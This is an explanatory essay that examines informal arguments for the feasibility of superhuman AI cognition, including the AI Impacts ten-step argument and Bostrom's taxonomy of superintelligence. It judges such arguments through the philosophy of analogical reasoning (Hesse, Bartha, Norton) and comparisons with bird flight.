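# Arguments that superhuman cognition is feasible: analogy, coincidence and physical limits

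## What do arguments for the feasibility of superhuman cognition claim?

Superhuman cognition is performance clearly above that of the most capable humans, either on one stated task or across most cognitive tasks. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers rewrote Good's reasoning as a series of premises, so that opponents could see exactly what they would have to deny.

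Nobody can test the broad version of the claim directly until somebody builds such a system, so its defenders mostly argue informally. They point out that the human brain exists, which shows that matter can think. They add that it would be an odd coincidence if humans had exactly the highest cognitive ability any mind can reach, that neurons are slow compared with transistors, and that aeroplanes outfly birds. AISafety.info, a website that explains AI safety to newcomers, combines several of these arguments. It argues that people have built bulldozers that are stronger than they are and aeroplanes that are faster, that evolution cannot plan ahead, and that humans are merely the first generally intelligent design that worked, so there is no reason to expect them to be close to the best one.

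Arguments that superhuman cognition is feasible are plausibility arguments, which are informal and give some reason to take a claim seriously before anyone can test or prove it. It is often unclear which claim they are meant to support, because "superhuman" and "feasible" each have several meanings. A person can argue well for a weak version of the thesis and then treat a strong version as established.

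### One task or most tasks

On single tasks, superhuman performance is old news. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, is the usual example. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) rates it superhuman at Go and not even competent at anything else. The rating comes from a scheme by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, which sorts AI systems by how well they perform and by whether they do so narrowly or generally. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) sets out the thresholds. A "competent" general system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "expert" one at the 90th and a "virtuoso" at the 99th, while a "superhuman" one outperforms every human. (That work puts AlphaGo one rung lower, at virtuoso, but it agrees that the program is narrow.)

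The contested claim concerns breadth, which is hard to define. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticize Morris and colleagues for treating generality as all or nothing, and prefer five grades based on the range of tasks a system masters. A claim that a system is "better than humans at most things" also depends on which tasks are counted, and these are rarely specified. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that whoever makes the claim usually chooses the tasks and can widen or narrow the set afterwards. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), existing measures neither cover the full breadth of human cognition nor offer robust comparisons with human performance.

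Definitions also differ in how far above humans a system must be. Chalmers uses "AI+" for a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond that human as that human is beyond a mouse. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual can, they are not intellects, and one cannot hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". An argument that AI+ is feasible may therefore fall far short of showing that AI++, or superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, is feasible.

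### Faster, in greater numbers, or better

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished three ways a system could surpass human intelligence. The EA Forum's glossary entries *Speed superintelligence*, *Collective superintelligence* and *Quality superintelligence* give his definitions. A speed superintelligence can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance far exceeds that of any current cognitive system across many very general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a typical human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent.

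*Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to the relevant chapter, compares being better at thinking with being a better baker, which can mean baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. In the guide's example of finding a fact on the internet quickly, a person sped up tenfold would need a tenth of the time. Ten people searching at once would finish only a little sooner than one, unless they found a clever way to divide the work. It is hard to say what a tenfold increase in the *quality* of thought would do, because nobody knows how to multiply quality by ten. Adding people helps most when a task splits into parts they can work on at the same time, but they have to spend time communicating, which a single fast thinker does not.

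Bostrom illustrates quality by the gap between humans and other animals. In his view, a better mind might carry out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot do at all, without necessarily being faster at the ones they can. He also thinks each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the others, for instance if a fast mind designed a better one, but that is a further claim and needs its own defence. Chalmers stipulates that an increase in speed alone does not count as an increase in intelligence. An argument from the slowness of neurons is therefore, in the first instance, one for a speed superintelligence. It needs another premise to show that a mind could understand what no human could.

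### Possible, feasible, likely, soon

Even with a fixed definition of "superhuman", an argument could reach any of four conclusions. Superhuman cognition may be physically possible, meaning consistent with the laws of nature. It may be technically feasible, meaning that real builders could create it with means they have or can obtain. It may be likely that somebody will build it eventually, or likely that somebody will build it soon. Each conclusion implies the earlier ones, since anything people build must be feasible and physically possible, but it does not imply the later ones.

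The first link can fail because something can be physically possible even if people can't make it on purpose. AI Impacts (2022), a research project on the long-run prospects of AI, gives the example of a waterfall whose water moves exactly as the water of Niagara Falls has moved over the last ten minutes. Such a waterfall is physically possible, since the Falls have just done it, but people may never be able to reproduce it deliberately. The phrase "Niagara Falls ten minutes ago" identifies an arrangement of water but doesn't specify where any of the water should go. Even with a detailed specification, the water would soon stop matching it, because small errors in a turbulent flow grow. AI Impacts also gives the example of a hash function, which turns an input into a short string of characters. Someone who has only the string may know that a matching input exists but have no practical way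 to find one.

Human choice or bad luck can break the second link. Chalmers attaches the phrase "absent defeaters" to his conclusions, and he uses "defeater" to mean anything that stops intelligent systems from exercising a capacity they have to create other intelligent systems. His examples include a nuclear war that sets technology back enormously, and a decision that superhuman machines would be a bad thing, followed by a ban on the research that could lead to them.

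As for the third link, Good expected his ultraintelligent machine by 2000, but his arguments that such machines will come don't imply any particular date. Bostrom made the general point in 1998 that a study of physical feasibility shows, at best, what will happen if people want it to happen, and leaves open when. He did offer dates in the same paper, but he based them on trends in computer hardware. Chalmers takes "before long" to mean "within centuries". In 2010 he thought human-level AI was more likely than not before 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

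People who think superhuman AI will arrive soon need a different kind of evidence from analogies with brains or birds, and they usually know it. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* says there is a serious chance of AI far smarter than humans within the coming decade. It first cites the record of recent systems. The best language models were barely coherent in 2019 but answered questions fluently by early 2023.

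Even careful writers easily shift between these conclusions. AI Impacts published its argument on 6 August 2022 with the first part under the heading that superhuman AI is very likely to be "physically possible". The wiki version, AI Impacts' *Will Superhuman AI be created?* (2022), puts the same steps under a heading about what is "physically feasible at some point in time".

### Two senses of "plausible"

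The same conclusion can be plausible in two senses, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) calls probabilistic and modal. In the probabilistic sense, a plausible hypothesis has some degree of probability. John Stuart Mill thought of analogies this way, holding that every resemblance between two things, unless known to be irrelevant, makes it somewhat more probable that they share a further feature. The modal sense, which philosophers call prima facie plausibility, has no degrees. It means that there are enough initial grounds to investigate the hypothesis.

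Joseph Priestley's work on electricity illustrates the modal sense. In 1769 Priestley noted that a hollow charged sphere exerts no electrical influence on anything inside it. A hollow shell of uniform density likewise exerts no gravitational force on anything inside it, and gravity weakens with the square of the distance. He suggested that electrical attraction also weakens with the square of the distance. If the argument succeeds, it singles out this law as worth testing among the many hypotheses that the knowledge of the day allowed, without assigning it a probability.

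Writers on the future use "plausible" both ways, and few say which they mean. *What might we infer about optimized futures?*, an essay on the far future of technology, defines it as at least somewhat probable, "perhaps more than 10 percent likely". Chalmers uses both senses but distinguishes between them. He thinks that because evolution produced human intelligence, there is "at least a prima facie case" that people can produce AI, and he states any probabilities separately.

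The sense a person needs depends on what they are using the argument for. Someone deciding what to prepare for often needs only the weaker one. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) adopt "no human ceiling" as a planning assumption for safety research at Google DeepMind, separately from their assumption about timelines. They infer that human overseers alone will not be enough for sufficiently powerful systems.

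A reply to a sceptic who says superhuman cognition is impossible can also make a modest claim. *Four Background Claims* (2015) is an example from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI. It gives short answers to the objections that brains do something no computer can replicate, that the algorithms behind intelligence are too complex to program for centuries, and that humans are already near the peak of physically possible intelligence. In the same piece, MIRI's researchers say they tend to lack strong beliefs about when smarter-than-human machines will arrive.

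MIRI's *The problem* (2025) argues that building superintelligence with anything like present methods would be expected to end in human extinction. Its first key point is that there is no ceiling at human-level capabilities. Before supporting costly measures on that basis, a reader will want to know how probable this point is and how far above the human level the ceiling lies. Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* addresses the second question, asking how much more capable than humans AI could become and how easily it could get there. Much of the wider debate about AI risk takes the existence of such systems for granted. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, for example, starts by disputing whether superhuman AI systems would be "goal-directed".

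### The AI Impacts argument

The August 2022 argument from AI Impacts gathers most of the informal considerations into one numbered chain. Its conclusion is a claim about probability ("very likely"). It defines superhuman AI unusually, as a set of AI systems that *together* reach human-level performance across virtually all tasks and substantially surpass it on *some*, which is a lower bar than superhuman performance across most tasks. The ten steps follow in condensed form, each with the kind of inference it relies on.

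1. Human brains show that human-level intelligence is physically possible. (Existence proof: something is possible because an instance of it exists.)
2. We know of no reason to expect human brains to be near the limits of possible intelligence. (Absence of a known barrier.)
3. Artificial minds appear to have some intrinsic advantages over human minds. (Limit-based argument: from a bound on one system, here the brain, to what another can achieve.)
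4. So superhuman AI is very likely to be physically possible. (Conclusion from 1, 2 and 3.)
5. Its physical possibility strongly suggests that people can feasibly create it. (Absence of a known barrier, this time to building.)
6. Present AI systems have capabilities qualitatively similar to those of human minds, which suggests that modified versions of similar processes would match human minds. (Analogy.)
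7. So superhuman AI will very likely be feasible to create. (Conclusion from 4, 5 and 6.)
8. Superhuman AI would be very valuable economically, since it could do most human work better or more cheaply. (Largely from the definition.)
9. So there will be large incentives to create it. (Analogy with commercial software, whose makers keep a good part of the value.)
10. So somebody will probably create it. (Conclusion from 7 and 9.)

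In the first step, AI Impacts uses the whole human population, not a single brain, as the existence proof of human-level intelligence in its sense, because no one person can do every job as well as the best person at that job. If each brain had room for only one career's worth of knowledge, a machine that could follow any career might have to be much larger and more expensive than a brain. AI Impacts counts only the labour of the person who does a task as the cost of that task.

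In the second step, AI Impacts concedes that humans are at or near the limit on some tasks. People can play tic-tac-toe perfectly, and nothing could choose lunch from a menu much better than a person can. Better-than-human performance appears possible in Go and many other tasks, and even lunch could be chosen faster or more cheaply. AI Impacts says it has seen no careful accounting of how much improvement is possible.

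The third step makes two points. First, the brain developed under constraints that an artificial mind would not share, such as limits on energy use and on head size at birth. Second, electronic components far outperform biological ones on some measures; for example, they switch about ten million times faster. This step draws on Bostrom's 2014 book, as the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith summarised it.

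For the fifth step, AI Impacts gives two natural reasons why a possible thing might be intractable to make: builders may be unable to turn its description into instructions, or unable to carry the instructions out. It judges that neither appears to apply to superhuman intelligence. It does not rely on the fact that people already make human brains by having children, because this does not straightforwardly show that they could deliberately build some other system of equal ability.

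The sixth step differs from the rest of the case for feasibility because it is an argument from analogy. In such an argument, two things are alike in some known respects, one has a further feature, and we conclude that the other probably has it too. Here the premise is that current systems resemble human minds in what they do, such as recognising images and writing fluent language, and the conclusion is that they can probably reach a similar level.

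The ten steps omit the most popular analogy, the one with flight. MIRI uses it to answer the sceptic who thinks humans are near the peak, as AI Impacts does with step 2. MIRI holds that humans are unlikely to be perfectly designed reasoners, "for the same reason" that birds were unlikely to be the fastest possible fliers. The argument then depends on whether the reason is the same, and so on what a wing and a brain have in common.

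## How should an argument from analogy be judged?

Any two things are alike in some ways and different in others, so a resemblance between a wing and a brain cannot by itself show that what is true of one is true of the other. Philosophers of science have long tried to say what else an analogy needs. They have identified several ways analogies fail, and the most recent of them largely agree on what to check first, but they have not found a rule that separates good analogies from bad ones.

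### The parts of the argument

Philosophers call the known case in an argument from analogy the source and the less known one the target. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued by analogy for life on other planets. The planets, like the Earth, orbit the sun and receive its light, several have moons, and all turn on an axis. Reid concluded that it was "not unreasonable to think" that living creatures inhabit them too. The philosopher Mary Hesse devised a table for such arguments in 1966, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses it to set out Reid's, with Mars as the target:

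| Earth (source) | Mars (target) |
|---|---|
| orbits the sun | orbits the sun |
| has a moon | has moons |
| turns on an axis | turns on an axis |
| is subject to gravity | is subject to gravity |
| supports life | may support life (inferred) |

In Hesse's terms, the horizontal relations are the similarities and differences between the two planets, read across a row. The vertical relations, read down a column, are the connections between a single planet's features, such as any effect that having a moon has on life.

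The economist John Maynard Keynes had already named the parts of such a comparison in a 1921 book on probability. The known similarities are the positive analogy and the known differences are the negative analogy. The neutral analogy consists of features of the source that the target may or may not share, including the one we want to project onto the target. Reid's table has no negative analogy because it leaves out every difference between Earth and Mars. *Analogy in the natural sciences* (Bartha, 2015) reproduces Hesse's simplest example, which does include one. The example concerns whether there are humans on the moon, given that the Earth and the moon are both spherical but only the Earth has an atmosphere.

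### Why counting similarities fails

John Stuart Mill came close to recommending that we judge such a table by counting its rows. He reasoned that if two things share nine out of ten known properties, the probability is 0.9 that the second has any other given property of the first. He restricted the method to things we already know a lot about, such as a newly discovered plant that resembles familiar ones.

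Even with that restriction, nobody can say how many properties a thing has. "Orbits the sun" could count as one similarity between Earth and Mars or as several, since both planets travel in the same direction, on nearly circular paths and in nearly the same plane. The selection of properties is also biased, because a person who offers an analogy picks out similarities and a critic picks out differences. Mill's method treats the known properties as a random sample.

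A deeper problem is that many similarities have no bearing on the conclusion. The philosopher Peter Achinstein made this point in 1964 with an analogy between swans and line segments. "Has the same colour as", applied to swans, follows the same logical rules as "is congruent with", applied to line segments. Each relation holds between a thing and itself. If it holds between one thing and another, it also holds in the other direction, and if it holds between a first and a second and between the second and a third, it holds between the first and the third. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but it would be absurd to infer that congruent line segments probably do too, and adding more similarities of this kind wouldn't help.

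Textbooks of logic therefore offer several guidelines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects eight:

- The more similarities there are, the stronger the analogy.
- The more differences there are, the weaker the analogy.
- The less we know about the two cases, the weaker the analogy.
- The weaker the conclusion, the more plausible the analogy.
- Analogies that involve causal relations are more plausible than those that do not.
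- Structural similarities count for more than superficial ones.
- Similarities and differences must be relevant to the conclusion.
- Several analogies with the same conclusion make the case for it stronger.

These guidelines are sensible, but they can conflict, and the list doesn't rank them. The logician Susan Stebbing, applying the fourth, found Reid's argument "suggestive" because it draws only the weak conclusion that there may be life elsewhere. Mill, applying the third, dismissed it because we know so little about the properties of other planets that might matter.

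The same conflict arises over minds. "Better minds than ours are possible" is a weak conclusion, which helps the argument, but we know little about what intelligence requires, which hurts it. "Plausible" can mean probable or worth investigating. Most of the guidelines concern how much support an analogy gives, so they suit someone who wants a probability. They offer little help in deciding whether an idea deserves investigation, apart from the requirement of relevance, and they include no way to tell what is relevant.

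### Causes and structure

Hesse tried to explain relevance in terms of causes, and she set three conditions for an acceptable analogy. First, the source and the target must share observable features, not just be described by the same equations. Second, in the source, the shared features must be causally connected with the feature being projected onto the target, and we must have no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of connection could hold in the target. Third, we must not know that the target lacks an essential property or causal relation of the source.

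Her example for the third condition is the old analogy between heat and a fluid. Heat flows from hotter places to colder ones, much as a fluid flows through a pipe, and the comparison helped physicists develop the theory of heat conduction. But the theory of fluid flow depends on the amount of fluid staying the same as it flows. Hesse held that the analogy was no longer acceptable once physicists discovered that heat is not conserved.

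Her conditions improve on counting similarities because an argument can fail them no matter how many similarities it lists. The swan argument fails the second condition, since the logical properties of "has the same colour as" do not cause swans to gather. But the conditions also exclude some good arguments. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve features that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its colour, its crooked path and its sulphurous smell. Pointed metal attracts the fluid, so he suggested that it might attract lightning too, and wrote: "Let the experiment be made." He knew that the twelve features and the attraction to points went together, but he knew of no causal connection between them. Mathematicians also use analogies, although there are no causes in mathematics.

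Meeting the causal condition does not guarantee a true conclusion either. As John Norton, a philosopher of science, points out in *The Material Theory of Induction*, living underwater is causally connected with having gills, yet whales have none.

The psychologist Dedre Gentner instead judged relevance by structure. Her theory gives little weight to isolated features (such as an object's colour), more to relations between things, and most to relations between relations (such as one event causing another). By her "systematicity principle", a fact is more likely to carry over to the target if it belongs to a connected system of relations that the target can share. The best analogy is then the one that matches the largest connected system. She and her colleagues turned the theory into a computer program called the structure-mapping engine.

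Gentner's measure can go wrong because it counts matching causal relations without distinguishing causes that help from causes that hinder. For example, biologists have found microbes in frozen lakes in Antarctica, which suggests that simple organisms might live on Mars. Mars is very cold today, like Antarctica, but it was warmer 3.5 billion years ago. Present-day Mars therefore matches Antarctica in more respects than ancient Mars does, and by the systematicity principle the analogy should give more support to life on Mars today. But cold makes life harder, and the Antarctic microbes survive in spite of it, so this similarity counts against life on present-day Mars.

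### Bartha's two tests

Paul Bartha, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on analogy, starts from the vertical relations. He holds that an analogical argument must pass two tests. First, the source must show a clear connection, which he calls the prior association, between the known similarities and the projected feature. This connection can be causal, but it can also be a mathematical proof, a statistical correlation or the function that a thing serves. Second, there must be reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target. This requires above all that there be no critical disanalogy, meaning a difference in a feature on which the connection depends.

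An example from geometry shows how the tests work. Of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area. By analogy, we might guess that of all boxes with a given surface area, the cube has the largest volume. Rectangles and boxes differ in many ways, and to find out which differences matter, we first need to know why the square has the largest area.

Suppose the sides of the rectangle are *a* and *b*. A fixed perimeter fixes the sum *a* + *b*, and two positive numbers with a fixed sum have their largest product *ab* when they are equal. The proof needs quantities whose sum is fixed and whose product gives the size of the figure. For a box with sides *x*, *y* and *z*, a fixed surface area fixes *xy* + *yz* + *zx*, the sum of the areas of three faces, and the product of those three areas is (*xyz*)², the square of the volume. Three positive numbers with a fixed sum also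 have their largest product when they are equal, so the best box is the one with equal faces, a cube. A critic may object that a fixed surface area does not fix *x* + *y* + *z*, but this difference is not critical, and the analogy even leads to a proof. The guess was worth pursuing even without a proof, because nobody knew of an obstacle.

Kenny Easwaran observes in his review of Bartha's book *By Parallel Reasoning* that this is a low bar, since one shared critical feature is sufficient if no critical difference is known. Bartha defends the low bar by comparing theories with used cars. Suppose a buyer is seriously considering one car, and a second car shares some of the features she cares about and, as far as she knows, doesn't differ in any of the others. It would be unreasonable for her to rule out the second car, although she need not buy it. Likewise, Bartha thinks a good analogy shows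 that a hypothesis is worth investigating, and that we should not expect it to show much more.

Easwaran also describes how the argument about Mars developed once researchers asked what life on Earth depends on. An atmosphere and liquid water seem essential, and the analogy weakened greatly when Mars appeared to lack them. It recovered when evidence emerged that Mars had both several billion years ago. The discovery of organisms in Antarctic ice and rock showed that cold need not rule life out, even if it makes life less likely. Some biologists have conjectured that life on Earth began in tide pools. The table lists "has moons" among Reid's similarities, but the moons of Mars are too small to raise tides, which may be a critical difference if the conjecture is right.

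One weakness of the two tests is that people must still judge which features are critical. Easwaran complains that leaving part of the evaluation to "good judgment" comes close to giving up on having a theory. This is a bigger problem for arguments about intelligence than for arguments about boxes, because nobody has a proof, or even an agreed theory, of which features of a brain its intelligence depends on.

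### Does an analogy need a known common fact?

Norton thinks the search for general tests is a mistake. In his view, philosophers keep adding conditions to the simple form of the argument, but there are always cases that the latest version does not fit. He holds that only particular facts can justify an analogy, and that in each good case a "fact of analogy", something true of both source and target, provides the support that people attribute to the resemblance.

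His clearest example is Galileo's discovery of mountains on the moon, published in 1610. Galileo watched through his telescope as the edge of the sunlit area advanced across the moon. Bright points appeared in the dark ahead of it, grew, and finally joined it. He compared them to mountain peaks on Earth, which catch the sun before the plains below. Some points lit up more than a twentieth of the moon's diameter from the edge. He assumed that the light reaching a peak travelled in a straight line and just grazed the moon at the edge of the sunlit area. He then used the geometry of triangles to calculate that the highest mountains were about four miles high.

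Norton says that Galileo's argument depends little on similarity, although it looks like a standard argument from analogy. The fact of analogy is that the dark patterns on the moon are shadows, formed by straight rays of sunlight just as shadows on Earth are. If we accept this, we can deduce that the moon has mountains and work out their height. The Earth is only a convenient example of an uneven body turning in light from one side. Galileo could equally have described a person's head turning towards a lantern, so that the tip of the nose lights up first.

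The risk lies in accepting the fact itself. Galileo suspected that a dense substance surrounded the moon, so he had to assume that it did not bend the light enough to create the bright points as a kind of mirage. Norton concludes that we should test an analogy by investigating such facts instead of refining general principles.

Engineers already do this. In the Reynolds analogy, they assume that a moving fluid loses heat and momentum to the walls of a tube by the same mechanism. If that is right, they can calculate the heat loss, which is hard to measure, from the friction, which is easy to measure. Engineers tested the analogy by measuring both, and found that it fails for smoothly flowing fluids and turbulent liquids, and holds only roughly for turbulent gases.

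Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, agrees that there is no universal rule and that Norton is right about Galileo. The laws of optics were known independently of the moon, so Galileo had separate support for his fact of analogy. But in many other cases, people reason by analogy because they don't yet know of any common fact. For example, mathematicians guessed about boxes before they had a theorem covering both rectangles and boxes. When an analogy succeeds, researchers nearly always find a unifying fact eventually, but at the start they are still looking for it.

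Bartha's example from physics is the acoustical analogy. Hot hydrogen gives off light only at certain frequencies, just as a tuning fork or a vibrating string produces sound only at certain frequencies. Some nineteenth-century physicists suggested that atoms might behave similarly, and looked for whole-number ratios between the frequencies of the light. The analogy was their only evidence, so by Norton's standard the inference was unjustified, although many people at the time found it plausible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that if Norton is right, there are no useful criteria for evaluating most analogical arguments.

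The acoustical analogy turned out to be wrong, which makes it an awkward example for both Bartha and Norton. A reasonable analogy can pass Bartha's tests and still mislead people for years. But looking for the ratios still seems reasonable, since that was how physicists found out the analogy was wrong. I think Bartha is right about what makes an idea worth investigating, and Norton is right about what it takes to rely on one.

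Arguments about minds usually resemble the tuning fork argument more than the moon argument, because Galileo had the laws of optics and there is no comparable theory of intelligence. When MIRI's researchers claim that humans fall short of perfect reasoning "for the same reason" that birds fall short of the fastest flight, they are proposing that the two cases are analogous. That claim needs support from outside the comparison before anyone can rely on it as Galileo relied on his analogy.

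### Hanson and Yudkowsky on reasoning about new things

In 2008 two bloggers argued about whether we can learn anything about machine minds from analogies. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and a founder of MIRI, opened with a broad attack on such arguments in *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*. He criticized the claim that a neural network, a program made of many simple connected units, would be intelligent because it resembles the brain. He objected that the units are very unlike biological neurons, and that earthworms have neurons too. His main objection was that two things that share one property need not share another.

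He contrasted this with a computer chip that adds numbers. The chip works because its designers understood addition well enough to prove that the transistors would carry it out, not because it resembles an abacus, which also adds. They could give the proof to somebody who had never heard of an abacus, and they can look for the faulty step if the chip gives a wrong answer. The builder of a network based on a resemblance has no such step to find if the network fails to think.

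A reader later commented under the post that Yudkowsky's passage on neural networks "has aged poorly". It has, since today's leading AI systems are neural networks. His logical point still holds, because the resemblance never guaranteed intelligence, as the earthworm shows. But the resemblance did give researchers a reason to experiment with networks, which is all that Bartha's low bar requires.

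The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Abstraction, Not Analogy* (2008) that whether a feature is "deep" depends on the question. Instead of contrasting surface resemblances with deep causes, he prefers to speak of abstractions, which leave out some details to emphasise others. To calculate how much energy a hammer delivers, we need its length, the mass of its head and how much energy it loses in recoil, but to decide whether it would look good on a wall, we need its texture and colours. A hammer and a mask with similar colours are therefore similar in a way that matters for decoration, but not for working out how much effort it takes to carry them around.

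Hanson analyzed the creation of machine minds using abstractions from academic work on innovation and economic growth. He claimed that, in those terms, the arrival of humans, farming and industry are relevantly similar to what machine minds might bring.

Yudkowsky replied the next day in *Whence Your Abstractions?* (2008). He argued that using one word, "singularity", for human brains, farming, industry and a self-improving AI almost settles the argument in advance, because the shared word leads us to expect the same from all of them. He distinguished two ways of predicting that Socrates will die if he drinks hemlock. We can classify him as human and note that humans have died of it before, or we can work out from his biochemistry what the poison will do to the junctions between his nerves and muscles, even if we have never seen it happen. Yudkowsky thought that only the second kind of reasoning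 can show us which groupings to trust in a new case.

Hanson replied in the comments that his list of events was not arbitrary, because thousands of researchers had tested the abstractions of growth economics over decades. This is a fair defence of applying those abstractions to economies, but it leaves open whether a self-improving AI resembles an economy in the respects that make the abstractions work.

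The dispute was partly about reference classes, the sets of past cases people use to predict a new one. Predicting this way is called taking the outside view, while the inside view relies on the details of the new case. Psychologists have found that the outside view works better for tasks like writing a textbook, because people who think through the details of their own project tend to be too optimistic.

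Yudkowsky had already explored the limits of this finding in *The Outside View's Domain*, an imaginary dialogue. His Plato argues that waking follows sleep, so life must follow death. When a sceptic, Phaecrinon, objects that death differs from sleep, Plato accuses him of making excuses, like a software manager who insists that his project will finish on time because his programmers are better. Phaecrinon then asks why life is not like a candle, which burns out and does not light again the next day. Plato finds it self-evident that life belongs with sleep and waking. If each finds his own reference class self-evident, they have no way to settle the matter. Evidence could bear on their disagreement if they argued instead about what happens inside a living thing.

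The manager and Phaecrinon both claim that their case is different, so we need a way to tell the two claims apart. The manager's excuse is weak because managers of other late projects could have said the same about their programmers, so the record of past projects already accounts for it. The record of people waking up, however, does not account for death. Bartha's tests support this distinction, since they depend on whether a difference affects the process that produced the result in the source. Hanson could accept that too, as he agrees that an analogy is bad when its abstractions offer too little relevant insight. Years later, in a passage that *Analogy Bank for AI Safety* quotes, he advised people who discuss AI risk to "vet your abstractions more".

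### A checklist for analogies about minds

These questions combine the tests above. The example is the sixth step of the AI Impacts argument, which is that AI systems can probably reach the human level because current ones already resemble human minds in what they do.

1. **What does the argument carry over, and how strong is the conclusion?** "AI can match humans on some further tasks" needs less support than "AI can match humans on virtually all tasks".
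2. **In the source, what connects the similarities with the projected feature?** AI systems and people both write fluently and recognise images. The defender must explain how, in people, these abilities are connected with the rest of human ability.
3. **Does the target lack anything on which that connection depends?** If people write well because they understand the world, and a system writes well for another reason, the difference may be critical. A similarity can hide such a difference, as the moons of Mars may do.
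4. **Does any shared feature count against the conclusion?** A limitation that AI systems share with people makes the two more alike, but it gives no reason to expect better performance.
5. **Is there evidence for the connection apart from the analogy?** With such evidence we can begin to rely on the conclusion. Without it, we have at most a reason to investigate.
6. **Would another source, chosen just as reasonably, point the other way?** If so, compare how the two sources work before deciding which of them the target resembles.

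## What do comparisons with flight, apes and machines show?

People who think superhuman cognition is feasible often point to things that already outdo people or animals, such as aeroplanes and bulldozers. Sceptics also use comparisons, the best known of which involves a monkey that climbs a tree to try to reach the moon. The two most useful questions from the checklist for judging these comparisons are what connects the similarities with the conclusion and whether there is a critical disanalogy.

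### Birds and aeroplanes

MIRI claimed that birds and human reasoners fall short for the same reason, which is probably the way evolution works. Evolution favours animals that survive and breed, so a bird that flies fast must also grow from an egg, find its own food and heal its own injuries. An engineer who wants speed can ignore those demands. Brains evolved under similar demands, so the comparison is initially plausible.

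| Flight (source) | Thought (target) |
|---|---|
| Birds fly | Brains think |
| Evolution favoured birds that survived and bred, not the fastest possible fliers | Evolution favoured brains that helped their owners survive and breed, not the best possible reasoners |
| Birds depend on muscle | Brains depend on neurons |
| Engines can deliver more power than muscle | Computers can be larger than brains and pass signals faster |
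| Known laws connect wing area and speed with lift | No agreed theory connects size and speed with intelligence |
| Aeroplanes fly faster and carry more than any bird | Machines may think better than any human (inferred) |

The fifth row matters most. A wing holds a craft up by pushing air downwards. The mass of air it pushes each second is proportional to the air's density (*ρ*), the wing's area (*S*) and the craft's speed (*V*). At a fixed wing angle, the downward speed it gives the air is also proportional to *V*, so the lift is proportional to *ρSV*². Doubling the speed therefore quadruples the lift. Engineers can use this relationship to predict the effect of a bigger wing and a stronger engine without studying birds.

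Nobody has a formula of this kind for thought. This is a gap in our knowledge rather than a known difference between the two cases, so by Bartha's standard the analogy still gives us a reason to investigate. But we can't rely on its conclusion the way an aircraft designer relies on the laws of lift.

Daniel Kokotajlo tries to narrow the gap in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), which stages a debate between two characters about when AI will transform the world. "Shorty" thinks human-level AI will arrive within a few years once people can train an artificial neural network as big as the brain for as long as a human lifetime. "Longs" replies that brains differ from artificial networks in many ways that nobody understands. Kokotajlo then moves the debate to the late nineteenth century. Shorty expects flying machines soon after engines match bird muscle in power for their weight, while Longs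 objects that birds flap, that air passes between their feathers, and that nobody knows how they soar or steer.

Kokotajlo guessed that power-to-weight ratio was the key variable, and his research assistant then collected data on historical engines. Powered flight arrived at about the time engines matched bird muscle on this ratio. He concludes that the Wright brothers' insight and experiments determined who invented the aeroplane but not the decade it was invented.

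Flight is one case, and Kokotajlo calls it weak evidence. He would like a study of other attempts to build something with an obvious counterpart in nature, to find out whether flight was typical. He also doesn't argue in the essay that size and training time are to minds what power-to-weight ratio is to flight. Even if they are, his graph concerns when machines match nature and provides little evidence about how far they can surpass it.

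His reply to people who appeal to the brain's complexity is stronger. Even if a simple network ten times the size of the brain could do everything a person can, evolution would still have produced a compact and intricate brain, because the larger one would use ten times the energy, slow its owner down and make birth even harder. We would therefore expect the brain to be intricate about equally whether or not a simple design would work, so its intricacy is barely evidence against a simple design.

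An objector therefore has to show that some property of the brain is necessary and also that engineers will struggle to reproduce it. Kokotajlo's example is the human ability to learn from little data. A person who learned as slowly as an AI system would be severely disabled, but he argues that AI may not need this ability, just as aeroplanes work despite burning energy in a way that would soon kill a bird. He also sketches a better version of the objection, that work such as running companies or designing chips changes too fast for a slow learner, which he finds good but not yet convincing. This reasoning removes a reason for doubt but adds hardly any positive reason to think that minds better than ours are possible.

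### Better at what?

Even in flight, machines have not surpassed birds on every measure. The SR-71 Blackbird, a spy plane, flew at more than three times the speed of sound, roughly forty times as fast as a pigeon at 50 miles per hour. But the pigeon is faster for its size, covering 75 body lengths per second compared with about 30 for the plane, according to HKUST's *Flight InSight 2018* (2018). A barn swallow can roll at more than 5,000 degrees per second, while an aerobatic plane can manage about 720. Birds also stay in the air in gusts that move about as fast as they do. According to UC Davis' *Geometric Analysis Reveals How Birds Mastered Flight*, this kind of agility depends on using instability in a controlled way.

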